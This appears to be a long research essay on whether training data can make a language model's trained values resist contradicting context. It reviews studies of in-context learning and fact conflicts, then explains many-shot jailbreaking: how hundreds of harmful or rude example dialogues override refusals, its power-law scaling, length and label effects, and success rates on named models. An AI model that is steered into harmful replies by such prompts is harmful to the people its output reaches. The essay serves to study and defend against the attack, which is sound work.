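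Most of their experiments fit this theory. On an artificial classification task, in-context learning faded when the inputs were slightly noisy, but not when the researchers doubled the noise and made memorising harder. In another version, where the context always held the answer, in-context learning lasted through millions of updates. With handwritten characters it weakened without vanishing. One result didn't fit, because with very noisy character images the model lost in-context learning even though memory never became more accurate. The theory also doesn't predict what happens when both routes are perfect, which is the case Singh, Chan and colleagues had studied.

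The analysis of noisy labels can also be applied to politeness. Suppose 10% of the replies in a corpus are rude, and the model sees one earlier reply before predicting the next. If rudeness occurs at random, always predicting politeness is wrong 10% of the time. Copying the earlier reply's tone is wrong whenever the two replies differ, which happens 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), so training favours always predicting politeness. But if every conversation is either entirely polite or entirely rude, copying is never wrong, while always predicting politeness is still wrong 10% of the time.

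Real conversations are probably closer to the second case, since a hostile forum thread tends to stay hostile. If so, matching the tone of the context will keep improving a model's predictions on ordinary text, and more training on the same text wouldn't remove the tendency. The text would have to change, for instance by including conversations in which someone stays polite after a run of rude replies. This extrapolates from labels to conduct, but I think it is the theory's most important lesson for the proposal.

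### How many patterns a model can memorise

The number of different patterns in the data also matters. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, which are random processes where the next state depends only on the current one. A model can predict such a sequence by retrieval, which means identifying the memorised chain that the sequence resembles and applying what it knows about that chain. It can also use inference, which means counting how often each state has followed each other state so far, and only this method works well on a new chain.

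With a moderate number of chains, models began with retrieval, switched to inference and then slowly returned to retrieval because retrieval fits the training data better. Park and colleagues described each model's predictions as a weighted mixture of these strategies. Using weights estimated only from familiar chains, they correctly predicted the decline in performance on new ones.

Retrieval still depends on the context, since the model uses the sequence to decide which memorised chain applies, so the fading of in-context inference may not protect trained values. If a model has read a lot of rude dialogue, three hundred insults in the prompt only have to indicate which familiar kind of speaker comes next. The model doesn't need to learn rudeness from them, so it could still respond to them even if it had lost inference entirely.

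In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found two thresholds in the same kind of task. With fewer than about 94 chains, the model memorised them and never learned to infer transitions. With between 94 and roughly 7,000, it learned inference and later lost it. They expect inference to last indefinitely with more than 7,000 chains.

The lower threshold depends on which circuit forms first. The threshold doubled when the researchers slowed the inference circuit, and rose tenfold when they sped up memorisation by telling the model which chain it was seeing. The upper threshold seems to depend on how many chains the network can store and retrieve. The researchers extrapolated it from how long inference lasts before disappearing. This time grows roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)² for K chains, so halving the distance to the threshold makes inference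 last about four times as long.

The implications for larger models are unclear. Park and colleagues found that a model four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before inference appeared, presumably because it could memorise more easily. In the character experiments, however, wider models kept in-context learning for longer. Web text surely contains an enormous number of distinct patterns, but large language models also have enormous capacity, and neither has been measured in a way that would place such a model on this scale.

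The variety of the patterns matters as well as their number. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) studied a task in which the context gives examples of a hidden linear rule. It used kernel machines, simple learners with fixed internal features, which cannot form circuits. As the amount of data grew, these learned the average training rule, then a general method that worked on new rules, and finally the individual training rules. The general method is roughly a simplified version of the memorised solution, so in-context learning here is a stage of underfitting. In transformers, removing statistics of the training rules beyond their mean and covariance substantially delayed memorisation, even though the number of rules stayed the same.

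Shared circuits therefore can't fully explain why in-context learning fades. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) supports this conclusion by showing that in-context learning faded in transformers that never formed induction heads.

### Has it happened in language models?

*Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) found that a narrow form of in-context learning faded during training in several models of the BERT type, an early design that fills in missing words. The paper tested whether the models could use context to interpret tokens they had never seen, as a reader can tell that "gluck" is a noun in "the gluck is wug". At checkpoints saved during training, the researchers replaced the noun and adjective with random embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside a model) and checked whether the model's internal representations still showed which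 was which. Accuracy peaked early in training and then fell to chance. On sentences such as "The happy is dog", the models also came to rely more on stored information about each word and less on its position.

The same thing happened in Pythia-1.4B, a text-generating model, on syllogisms of the form "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are". When X was an unseen token, accuracy rose early and later fell below chance, so the model had lost the ability to reason about unfamiliar tokens. In-context learning with familiar tokens such as ordinary letters, the kind people actually use, kept improving until accuracy was nearly perfect.

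Chan, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters, to memorise eight facts about where people live. They then wrote prompts placing each person in an invented city, Kjheergg. The original model answered "Kjheergg" all eight times. The fine-tuned model did so four times, gave the memorised city twice and produced a garbled name twice. When the prompt named a well-known city such as Toronto, the fine-tuned model almost always followed the prompt. Memorising a fact can make a language model less responsive to a contradictory prompt. But this was a tiny experiment with deliberate fine-tuning, and it doesn't show that in-context learning fades during ordinary pretraining.

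Singh, Chan and colleagues suggested that in-context learning might not have visibly faded in language models because text has many rare words and a Zipfian distribution, both of which delayed fading in their experiments. Training length looks like a poor way to control how much a model relies on context, because a developer couldn't easily predict when fading would begin, and nothing in these experiments suggests that in-context learning of insults would fade before in-context learning of translation.

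### Resetting what the model has memorised

Anand and colleagues also found a way to control the balance during training. They started with active forgetting, an existing method that replaces all token embeddings with random values every k updates without resetting the rest of the network. The model repeatedly loses what it has stored about individual words, so its other layers must learn to infer a word's role from context. With k = 1,000, models handled unseen tokens almost perfectly on an artificial grammar task, but they stopped storing useful information in their embeddings.

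A modification called temporary forgetting resets the embeddings every k updates for the first N updates, then trains normally. The model keeps the context-based method it has learned and can then memorise common words too. A larger N makes it rely less on memory for those words, while a very small N preserves the context-based method only some of the time. L2 regularisation didn't preserve the model's ability to handle unseen tokens.

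A variant for already-trained models replaces the embeddings of about 10% of tokens with random ones at each update, then restores the originals. After 2,000 such updates on Wikipedia text, GPT-2 large's accuracy on syllogisms with unseen tokens rose from 2% to 92.7%, while its accuracy with ordinary letters barely changed.

All of these methods increase reliance on context, whereas the proposal would need a method that holds back the context-based circuits. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes a simplified model by Nguyen and Reddy in which a penalty on the induction mechanism causes memorization to replace in-context learning. Such a penalty would weaken in-context learning in general, not just its ability to override trained values.

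Temporary forgetting is more encouraging as evidence that one model can use memory for some inputs and context for others, and that developers can adjust the split. But it splits inputs by how common their tokens are. Insults consist largely of common words, and no single word's embedding stores politeness, so resetting embeddings offers no obvious way to protect politeness.

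## When the context contradicts what the model learned, which one wins?

Context can override training only when the two disagree, and in most of the experiments so far they did not. Researchers have studied such disagreements mainly with facts, because it is easy to write a false sentence about a capital city and check which answer the model gives. Experiments with facts also provide the most direct evidence that changing the statistics of training text changes how much a model relies on context rather than its weights.

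### Familiar facts are harder to override

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) told models a false capital for a country, such as London for Poland, and then asked for that country's capital. They paired each of 248 countries with the capitals of all the others and counted how often the names occur in the Pile, the public corpus behind the Pythia models. Models gave the real capital more often for countries that are common in the corpus. Models were also less likely to adopt a common false capital, such as Beijing, than an obscure one, such as Palikir. Larger models kept to the real capital more often, starting with the most common countries.

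Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measured how far a context moves all of a model's answer probabilities, even if its top answer stays the same. For a question about a given person or place, they defined

susceptibility = average over contexts of KL(answers with the context ‖ answers without it)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero if the context changes nothing. When a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters was asked open-ended questions, real names had significantly lower susceptibility than invented ones on 73 of 122 topics. Susceptibility correlated only weakly (−0.23) with how often a name occurs near its answer in the corpus. Familiarity seemed mainly to limit how high susceptibility could go. Rare names ranged from hardly to very susceptible, while very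 common ones were seldom very susceptible.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the capitals test on 31 models. In 17 of them, the learned capital was clearly harder to override for common countries, but the effect was absent in the largest, Qwen3-32B. The Qwen3 models were trained on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as Pythia, so they may have learned even the rare countries thoroughly. Alternatively, the general word frequencies the researchers had to use may be a poor guide to Qwen's private training data. If the first explanation is right, frequency matters mostly while a fact is still half-learned, and adding more examples of an already common value might achieve little.

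### Fifty thousand invented people

These are correlations, and countries that people often write about differ from the others in many ways. In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) changed the training data directly. They invented 50,000 people, each with a birth date, a birth city, a university and a major. For each person, they generated six paragraphs that stated these facts in different words and in a different order. They used five for training and the sixth as context in the tests. The test questions were unfinished sentences, worded differently from all six paragraphs, such as one that stops just before the birth city. There were 200 possible cities, so a random guess would be right once in 200 attempts.

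The researchers trained an 8-layer transformer in the style of GPT-2 from scratch for 16,000 updates, testing it repeatedly along the way. To measure recall, they gave it only an unfinished sentence about someone from the training data. To measure context use, they gave it a paragraph about someone who wasn't in the training data, followed by an unfinished sentence about that person. To measure which source it preferred when the two conflicted, they gave it a paragraph with altered facts about someone from the training data, then checked whether it completed the sentence from the paragraph or from memory.

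The first property they examined was repetition within a document. The model learned to use its context when documents had more than one paragraph about the same person, so that earlier sentences helped it predict later ones. But it then relied on the context too much, and almost always followed a paragraph that contradicted something the model had learned.

The model stopped answering correctly as soon as a paragraph contradicted the facts it had learned, even though it had stored them about as firmly as a model can. Without any context, it gave the correct answer a probability of 99.8%. This is a problem for the version of the proposal that tries to embed values more deeply and leaves in-context learning alone. A value could pass every test that lacks a contrary context and still be overridden as soon as the context contradicts it.

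### One wrong value in a hundred

Kim and colleagues next made the documents slightly inconsistent by replacing some values with wrong ones. A person might have one birth date in the first paragraph and another in the second. Errors in just 1% of values were enough to reverse the model's preference. It still followed the context early in training, but began to answer from memory once its recall had stabilised.

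A rough calculation shows why so little noise could matter. When documents are perfectly consistent, copying an earlier mention and remembering the fact are both always right, so training gives the model no reason to prefer memory. Now suppose each mention has a 1% chance of being wrong. Copying a single earlier mention fails about 2% of the time, because either that mention or the new one could be wrong. Memory fails only when the new mention is wrong, which happens 1% of the time, so it is the better predictor by about one percentage point.

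The noise also made the model worse at using context. With 1% noise, its accuracy on people it had never encountered fell to 31.5% by the end of training, even though the answer appeared only in the context. With 5% and 10% noise, the model switched to memory earlier and its use of context suffered more.

The researchers looked at the model's attention as it completed sentences about these unfamiliar people. Early on, most of the attention went to the relevant fact in the paragraph. Later it moved to the person's name, although the model had nothing stored under that name. Kim and colleagues hypothesise that memory had become the default for everyone, so the circuits that read the context received less and less training signal, and weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, then eroded them. (In the image experiments, a similar penalty on large weights had preserved in-context learning,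 so its effect seems to depend on the task.)

The third property was a Zipfian distribution of people. With the same 1% noise, this raised accuracy on unfamiliar people from 31.5% to 84.0%. The training examples kept including people the model had not memorised, so it still had to use the context. A Zipfian exponent of 1 worked best, as it had for images. At 0.5, context use decayed during training, and at 2, the model failed to develop recall.

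With all three properties present, the model confidently recalled facts about people who were common in its training data, and it kept to those facts when a paragraph contradicted them. For rare people, it followed the paragraph. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to selective weakening, and the researchers never had to label which facts the model should protect. But the selection depends on how familiar a fact is, so a developer who wanted a model to keep to something important would also have to make it appear often in training.

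The balance also depended on how much the model had to memorise. With 100,000 or 200,000 equally common people and the same amount of training, it learned to use the context but never developed good recall. There is therefore no particular reason to expect the 1% figure to produce the same result in a different corpus.

### The same sequence in Pythia and OLMo

Kim and colleagues then looked for these patterns in models trained on real text. They used Pythia, whose developers released copies of the models from many points in training, so they could track how the balance between recall and context use changed. They tested recall with real countries, context use with 100 invented countries that had invented capitals, and which of the two the models favored in a conflict with real countries given false capitals.

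The sequence was the same as with the biographies. Pythia learned to use its context before it learned to recall capitals. When context and memory conflicted, it preferred the context at first and gradually shifted towards memory, though it remained good at using the context for invented countries. Across sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the larger models ended up with a stronger preference for memory. OLMo-7B, another model with public checkpoints, developed in a similar way.

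Web text repeats and contradicts itself and has a skewed distribution, so the biography experiments would predict this result. But it is weaker evidence than those experiments because the researchers did not change any of these properties in Pythia's corpus. A model that simply takes longer to memorise capitals than to learn copying would probably show much the same sequence.

### Instruction tuning can reverse the balance

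Kim and colleagues then instruction-tuned Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B (supervised fine-tuning on requests and responses) with a public dataset called Tulu. Pythia's preference for stored knowledge fell from 0.87 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, and OLMo's also fell. A comparatively short period of tuning reversed a preference built up over all of pretraining. The researchers suggest that instruction data typically encourage a model to follow its context faithfully.

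They returned to the biographies to test whether noise in the post-training data alone could shift the balance between memory and context. Fine-tuning used only 500 updates on documents about 1,000 people. A model pretrained with 1% noise relied less on its memory after fine-tuning on clean documents. A model pretrained without noise, which had almost always followed the context, relied more on its memory after fine-tuning on documents with 1%, 5% or 10% noise. More noise had a larger effect, and the change was greatest for the facts the model had learned best.

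If 500 updates can install a preference for memory over context, a developer might be able to adjust the balance without repeating the main pretraining run. But a similar number of updates can probably remove that preference, and every assistant goes through post-training after pretraining, so a preference instilled by pretraining data may not last.

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) found that instruction tuning had the opposite effect. The researchers compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They presented each false claim either as a single sentence or as a fluent passage with supporting detail, and recorded how often the model followed it.

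| Model | Single false sentence, base → tuned | Fluent false passage, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% → 26.3% | 98.3% → 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% → 22.0% | 100% → 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% → 36.9% | 99.7% → 99.2% |

Tuning made all three models much more sceptical of a false sentence on its own but barely affected their response to a passage. Pandere and colleagues attribute the difference to the coherence of the evidence. Repetition may also contribute, since the passages stated the false answer three to five times. When Fouilhé and colleagues gave Pythia models a false sentence twice instead of once, models of every size preferred the false capital in 85% to 97% of cases.

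Fouilhé and colleagues also found that the direction of post-training's effect varies between model families. Post-training lowered the use of stored knowledge by an average of 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct version of Ministral-3.

Timing and data may explain some of this. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, found that reliance on the context rises at the start of instruction tuning and then falls as tuning continues. Their experiments included both Pythia and Tulu, so the same setup may give different results depending on when tuning stops. They trace the fall to the tuning data, in which the context often only repeats what the model has already learned. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, also report that tuned models can get worse at using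 information from the user, and they found that few examples in three tuning datasets depend on that information. In both cases the suspected cause is how often a good answer in the data requires the context, which is much the same quantity that Kim and colleagues varied in pretraining.

Tuning seems to shift the balance between context and memory by adjusting how strongly existing attention heads act, which may be why it works so quickly. Pandere and colleagues identified heads that promote the answer from the context and others that promote the remembered one, and largely the same heads mattered before and after tuning. Yu and colleagues had earlier got a Pythia model to give the false capital 88% of the time by rescaling a single head. It was harder to push the model towards its memory, which is what a developer would need to do to protect a value.

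### How much depends on the question

All of these preferences can change with the wording of the prompt, so a single measurement can make them look more stable than they are. Fouilhé and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital in a standard question-and-answer format, but gave it 95% of the time when the final sentence began "Of course, the capital of". Both prompts contained the same false statement. Kim and colleagues measured Pythia's drop from 0.87 to 0.18 with one style of question, and a different style might have produced a much larger or smaller drop.

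*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) found a similar sensitivity in commercial assistants. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 accepted a single false sentence about 99% and 98% of the time, regardless of how well known the fact was. How well known it was mattered once the assistant had given its own answer earlier in the conversation. Claude then accepted the false claim for 95% of obscure facts but 72% of well-known ones, and GPT-5.5's figures were almost identical.

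An explicit instruction had a larger effect than either. When the prompt told the models to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, Claude accepted 8% of the false claims and GPT-5.5 accepted 6%. So these models can resist a false context, but they usually don't because a question that follows a document looks like a question about the document. Part of what researchers call a preference for context is a reasonable reading of the user's request. *Task Matters* makes the related point that repeating the contextual claim helps on tasks that depend only on the context and hurts performance on tasks that require stored knowledge.

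The insulting prompt is similarly ambiguous, since a few hundred rude replies could be read as a request for another. If the model reads them that way, data that teach it to distrust unreliable statements might not help, because the examples aren't claims that could be false.

### Does any of this apply to values?

In the biography experiment, noise made it useful to remember facts because every fact had a right answer. A person's birth city is the same across documents, so a model that remembers it does better whenever a document contains a mistake. Ordinary text has no single correct level of politeness, so a model probably predicts better by matching the tone of the earlier replies.

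Making people's manners less consistent in the pretraining data would give the model a reason to fall back on a default, most likely how people behave on average in the corpus. That might help with politeness, if most replies in the corpus are polite, but it could do harm where the average differs from what developers want. Ordinary text probably has few speakers who refuse on principle to explain something dangerous, so a model that fell back on its pretraining average might refuse less. Developers instil much of the tendency to refuse in post-training, after the model has already learned how far to trust its context.

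A model also seems to learn more than one set of values. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) reports that even before instruction tuning, Qwen2.5-32B expressed a value most strongly with a persona that supported it and least strongly with one that opposed it. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that pretraining corpora cover domains with different values and that these differences carry over to the model. A rude context may therefore not contradict anything the model learned.

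Disputed facts could be a better comparison for politeness than capitals are, because the corpus presents politeness in several competing versions. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) discusses facts that change over time or that people disagree about. The training data contain several answers for these facts, so the model's memory can hold conflicting answers. Jeripity Venkata separates the *strength* of a fact, meaning how often the model encountered it, from its *uniqueness*, meaning how consistently the data gave one answer. In a sample of 450 facts, only strength predicted resistance to contradicting context. But these were mostly stable facts, such as who directed a film, and uniqueness was estimated from how often people had edited the subject's Wikidata entry. It is still unknown whether frequency also protects something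 that the corpus presents in competing versions.

Frequent examples of politeness may still make it harder to override in context. Post-training gives the model a very large number of examples of one character, the Assistant, who is nearly always polite. If the model represents the Assistant as a particular character, as Marks and colleagues suggest, then "the Assistant is polite" might work like a fact about a familiar person, and repeated examples should help that fact hold up against a prompt full of insulting replies. Du and colleagues have a small result that points this way. When they tested a Pythia model on the relationships between famous pairs, its answers about enemies were less susceptible to contrary contexts than its answers about friends. A model learns that Harry Potter and Voldemort are enemies from many scenes and descriptions, much as it would have to learn a character's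 manners. The result comes from one model and two wordings of the question, so it is only suggestive.

The attention results in the biography experiment also give some support to this view. The shift towards memory extended to people the model had never encountered, which suggests it had learned a general habit rather than a separate rule for each fact. Such a habit might extend to conduct as well, but it also ruined the model's ability to learn about new people.

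Even if the comparison holds, these experiments involve far less pressure than an attack does. Kim and colleagues contradicted each fact with one paragraph, whereas a many-shot prompt contains hundreds of examples. Length alone isn't enough to override memory. In *Harnessing the Unseen*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025) surrounded a contradicting passage with more and more irrelevant text, and Llama-3.1-8B increasingly answered from memory. But nearly all of the text in a many-shot attack is evidence for the same behaviour, and repeating a false sentence once was enough to overcome most of Pythia's resistance.

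The biography method could be adapted to test conduct more directly. Researchers could replace birth cities with manners, making each invented character consistently courteous or consistently rude across many conversations on different subjects, except in a small share of replies. Some characters would be common and most would be rare. The researchers would then put a growing number of contrary dialogues in the prompt and measure how many it takes to change each character's manners. If common characters kept their manners through hundreds of dialogues while new ones took theirs from the prompt, the same statistics would be worth trying in a larger model. If the common characters took only a few more dialogues to change than the rare ones, frequency and noise would only have delayed the change.

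## How does a many-shot attack strengthen with more examples?

Anil and colleagues measured how a many-shot attack strengthens with more examples. They ran most of their tests on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, and some on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B.

"Many-shot Jailbreaking" tested the attack with an insult test, harmful requests, and yes-or-no questions about malign traits such as psychopathy. The attack on Claude 2.0 never worked with five examples but worked consistently with 256. About 128 examples were enough to make all five models give the malign answers to the personality questions. On the harmful requests, the success rate was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. Some of the researchers then used separate code to repeat the attack on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. It succeeded against Claude 2.0 more often than any other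 attack in that benchmark.

### A steady curve behind a sudden failure

On all three kinds of test, the power law for the negative log-likelihood of the bad reply had the form

negative log-likelihood = C × n^(−a) + K

where n is the number of examples. If K is zero, C is the value after a single example, and the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The exponent a sets how steeply the line falls. K is a floor that the curve approaches but never reaches, however long the prompt.

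Suppose, with invented numbers, that C = 10, a = 0.3 and K = 0. Each tenfold increase in the number of examples halves the negative log-likelihood. The probability of the bad reply is about 1 in 22,000 after one example, 1 in 150 after ten and 1 in 12 after a hundred. It reaches 37%, a negative log-likelihood of 1, at around 2,150 examples. A tester who sampled a few dozen replies at each length would probably see no bad replies with ten or fewer examples, although the probability rises more than a hundredfold over that range.

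The table shows how the probability of the bad reply changes if a developer improves one parameter at a time.

| Examples | C = 10, a = 0.3, K = 0 | C doubled to 20 | a halved to 0.15 | K raised to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | 0.0000002% | 0.005% | 0.0002% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 0.004% | 0.08% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 8% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 28% | 8% | 3% | 1.4% |
| 10,000 | 53% | 28% | 8% | 2.6% |

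In a test with one example, doubling C makes the bad reply 22,000 times less likely, but it only raises the number of examples needed for a 37% chance of that reply from 2,150 to about 21,700. Halving a makes no difference with one example, but it raises the number needed to about 4.6 million, the square of the original number. With K at 3, the probability of the bad reply can never exceed 5%.

At 100 tokens per example, 2,150 examples would take up about 215,000 tokens, 21,700 about 2.2 million, and 4.6 million about 460 million. The longest context that Anil and colleagues mention is 10 million tokens. A lower exponent could therefore make an attack impractical, though still possible in principle. These example counts are extrapolations, because the measured curves only go up to hundreds of examples.

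The absolute values also mean different things in different tests. For a yes-or-no question, a negative log-likelihood of 1 means that the model gives the bad answer 37% of the time. In the insult test, the values stay above 100 because the measure covers every word of one particular insulting reply, and the model could insult the user in many other ways. Curves for written replies are therefore useful for comparing the same replies under different conditions.

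A low chance of a bad reply matters more when someone can keep asking. In the invented example, a prompt with ten examples has a 0.7% chance of producing a bad reply, but a hundred independent attempts would have a 49% chance of producing at least one. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a similar effect without any examples in the prompt. When they sampled 100 responses to each unchanged request, the attack success rate reached 50%, even under the stricter of two ways of judging the responses.

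### What moved the start of the curve and what moved the slope

Changing the labels that mark the two speakers moved the start of the curve of attack strength against number of examples, but left its slope about the same. If anything, the unfamiliar labels made the attack more effective. Anil and colleagues suggest this is because safety training had used only the standard labels. Without the normal chat format, the model apparently lost some of its politeness but could still pick up a pattern.

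As standard post-training with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning progressed, the initial probability of a harmful reply fell, but the exponent did not, and K didn't change noticeably. Even training on many-shot prompts left the exponent largely unaffected.

Reinforcement learning can make a model more confident in general, which would lower the probability of any unusual reply, harmful or not. The researchers tested whether this explained the change by rescaling the model's confidence across a range of settings. The best setting undid only a small part of the change, so most of it had some other cause.

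Standard post-training is like doubling C in the table. The researchers acknowledge that this might be enough for a model with a limited context window. But they found that adding a second kind of jailbreak to the examples could make harmful replies more likely at every prompt length, which would cancel some of the gain. They conclude that a lasting solution has to lower the exponent or raise K.

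Changing the pretraining data would be most valuable if it affected the exponent, which post-training leaves unchanged. Anil and colleagues never varied the pretraining data, so their results don't show that it can, and an exponent that fine-tuning doesn't change might be unaffected by other changes too.

The exponent varies between models. In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents, and attacks on them needed fewer examples. In the tests on capitals, larger models were better at keeping to what they had learned, but those tests used a single false sentence. A larger model could be less likely to give the bad reply at first, yet become likely to give it after fewer examples. If so, a test with only one or two examples would make large models look safer than they are.

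The effect of model size also depends on the task. In an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, a formula in which size changed only the floor, not the exponent, fitted two harmless tasks well, one on common misconceptions and one on school mathematics. It did not fit the psychopathy questions. This is weak evidence that the exponents for different tasks can change separately, as selective weakening would require.

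The mechanism behind the power law is uncertain. Anil and colleagues offer a simplified model that resembles the function vectors discussed earlier. In this model, one attention head averages summaries of the examples, and the rest of the network uses that average to write the reply. With n random examples, the average differs from its long-run value by an amount proportional to 1/√n. These errors point in random directions, so to a first approximation they cancel out, and the gap between the expected success rate and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

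In this picture, more examples help because they give a more accurate estimate of the behaviour on display. The limit depends on what the rest of the network does with the estimate, so training could in principle change it without affecting how the head averages examples. But the simplified model predicts an exponent of 1 regardless of size, and the real exponents varied. (A Bayesian account, which treats each example as evidence about what kind of speaker is replying, gives a different reason for the growth.)

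### Is it the examples or just the length?

A prompt with hundreds of examples is also very long, and length might weaken safety training by itself. Kim, Lee and colleagues tested this in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025), using Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models and prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They filled the prompts with harmful question-and-answer pairs, ordinary pairs, a single pair repeated many times, continuous prose or meaningless filler. Each prompt ended with one of 50 requests that models refuse when asked directly.

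Prompt length predicted the attack's success better than the number of examples. Fitting 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples into the same space mainly changed the length at which the attack began to weaken. In the Llama models, ordinary questions and answers and even meaningless text worked at least as well as harmful examples. Success peaked in fairly short prompts, fell, and then rose again near the maximum length, which doesn't fit a simple power law.

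If many-shot attacks work because the prompt is long, rather than because the model learns from the examples, the proposed training data would not help against them, since it is meant to make the model learn less from its context.

However, the main experiments began every prompt with an instruction designed to get around the model's rules. With a harmless instruction, the models mostly resisted, though their resistance weakened near the maximum length. So the long text may mostly have made a different jailbreak more effective. Kim, Lee and colleagues also measured success rates instead of log-likelihoods, so their results can't show whether harmful examples gradually made bad replies more likely by amounts too small for a test to detect.

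Their most informative result comes from Llama-3.1-8B before instruction tuning. Harmful examples made this base model's harmful replies more common, while ordinary examples had little effect, as in-context learning would predict. After tuning, the model resisted harmful examples better and ordinary ones worse. Llama's developer, Meta, has reported improving Llama 3.1's defences against many-shot attacks through fine-tuning, so the tuned model may have learned to treat a long run of harmful dialogues as a sign of an attack. Ordinary text would lack that sign, which would explain why harmless filler worked better, but this is only a guess.

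Other results are hard to explain by length alone. In one test by Anil and colleagues, examples from several topics made Claude 2.0 comply with requests on a topic none of them covered, but examples from a single topic did not. Kim, Lee and colleagues found no consistent advantage for varied topics in their models. They suggest the results may differ because they used public datasets, whereas Anil and colleagues had a model write new examples.

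*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) reports that attacks on multimodal models succeeded more often as the number and share of harmful examples rose. Harmless examples made the attacks less successful. This is the opposite of what happened with the tuned Llama models, and it is the expected result if models learn from the examples in the prompt.

The content of the prompt can also have an effect while the prompt is still fairly short. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, tracked how Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B represent a fixed harmful request as they added examples. With one example, the representation was in the region associated with harmful requests, which models normally refuse. It moved steadily with two, four and eight examples, and at 16 it was in the region associated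 with harmless requests. Chen and colleagues argue that reading the examples is roughly equivalent to fine-tuning the model on them, which could explain the direction of the movement. But their formula for the size of the shift averages over the examples instead of adding them up, so it doesn't by itself explain why 300 examples would have more effect than 30.

A few words at the end of a long prompt can restore a refusal, so length doesn't destroy the trained value. When Chen and colleagues placed one example of a refusal after the final request, the attack's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 63.5% to 4.2%. The same example at the start of the prompt only reduced it to 58.0%. Similarly, when Anil and colleagues tested a 205-example attack on Claude 2.0, refusals at the start lowered success from 61% to 54%, while a written warning before and after the attack lowered it to 2%. As in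 the factual tests, where a warning about errors made assistants reject most false claims, the models could still act on their training at that length but needed a cue to do so.

Length has some effect of its own. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) found that surrounding a harmful request with long, harmless text can weaken a model's safety behaviour. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) studied AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, and padded their contexts to as much as 200,000 tokens. At the same length, some models refused more often and others less often. Performance on harmless tasks also fell by more than half at 100,000 tokens in models built for contexts of a million tokens or more, so the padding disrupted much more than refusals. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, irrelevant text made Llama-3.1-8B rely more on its memory for facts. If length simply made models follow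 the context over their training, the model should have relied on its memory less.

Two effects probably explain this. Long text makes refusals less reliable, with some models refusing more and others less, while bad examples usually make a model behave worse. Different training data might reduce the second effect, but the first would probably need a different remedy, such as safety training on long documents. Researchers could separate the two effects in a new model by keeping the prompt length fixed and changing only the share of rude replies.

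### How newer models fare

Many-shot attacks still worked on every model that Chen and colleagues tested in May 2026, but much less well on the stronger ones. Success against Qwen2.5-7B rose from 22.0% to 39.5% as the number of examples increased from 32 to 256. Rates also rose for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, but only to 10.7% and 12.1%. Llama-3.1-8B peaked at 63.5% with 64 examples. In the main comparison, which used 32 examples, attacks succeeded about 10% of the time against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That comparison also lists 39.5% for Qwen, the figure given elsewhere for 256 examples, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026.

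A model that resists many-shot prompts can still be vulnerable to other kinds of context. On one set of harmful requests, many-shot attacks succeeded against GPT-4o 10.1% of the time, while attacks that escalated gradually over a conversation always succeeded. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 10.2% and 88.9%. A developer who judged a change to the training data only by its effect on the many-shot curve could miss the larger weakness.

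Success rates from different studies are also hard to compare because studies judge success differently. Nguyen and colleagues measured a 96.0% success rate for one family of attacks when they checked the replies for keywords, but 2.7% when a language model judged whether the replies were harmful. A lower rate in 2026 than in 2024 may therefore partly reflect stricter judging.

Developers report large improvements in their newest models, though the published figures mostly measure other attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, says the model is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions. OpenAI reports a refusal rate of 91.5% on its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. The card's jailbreak section covers a fixed set of adversarial prompts and attackers that adapt over several turns.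 For the adaptive attackers, OpenAI measures how often the model withstands every attempt as the number of attempts grows. Because this test counts attempts rather than examples within a prompt, it gives no exponent to compare with Claude 2.0's.

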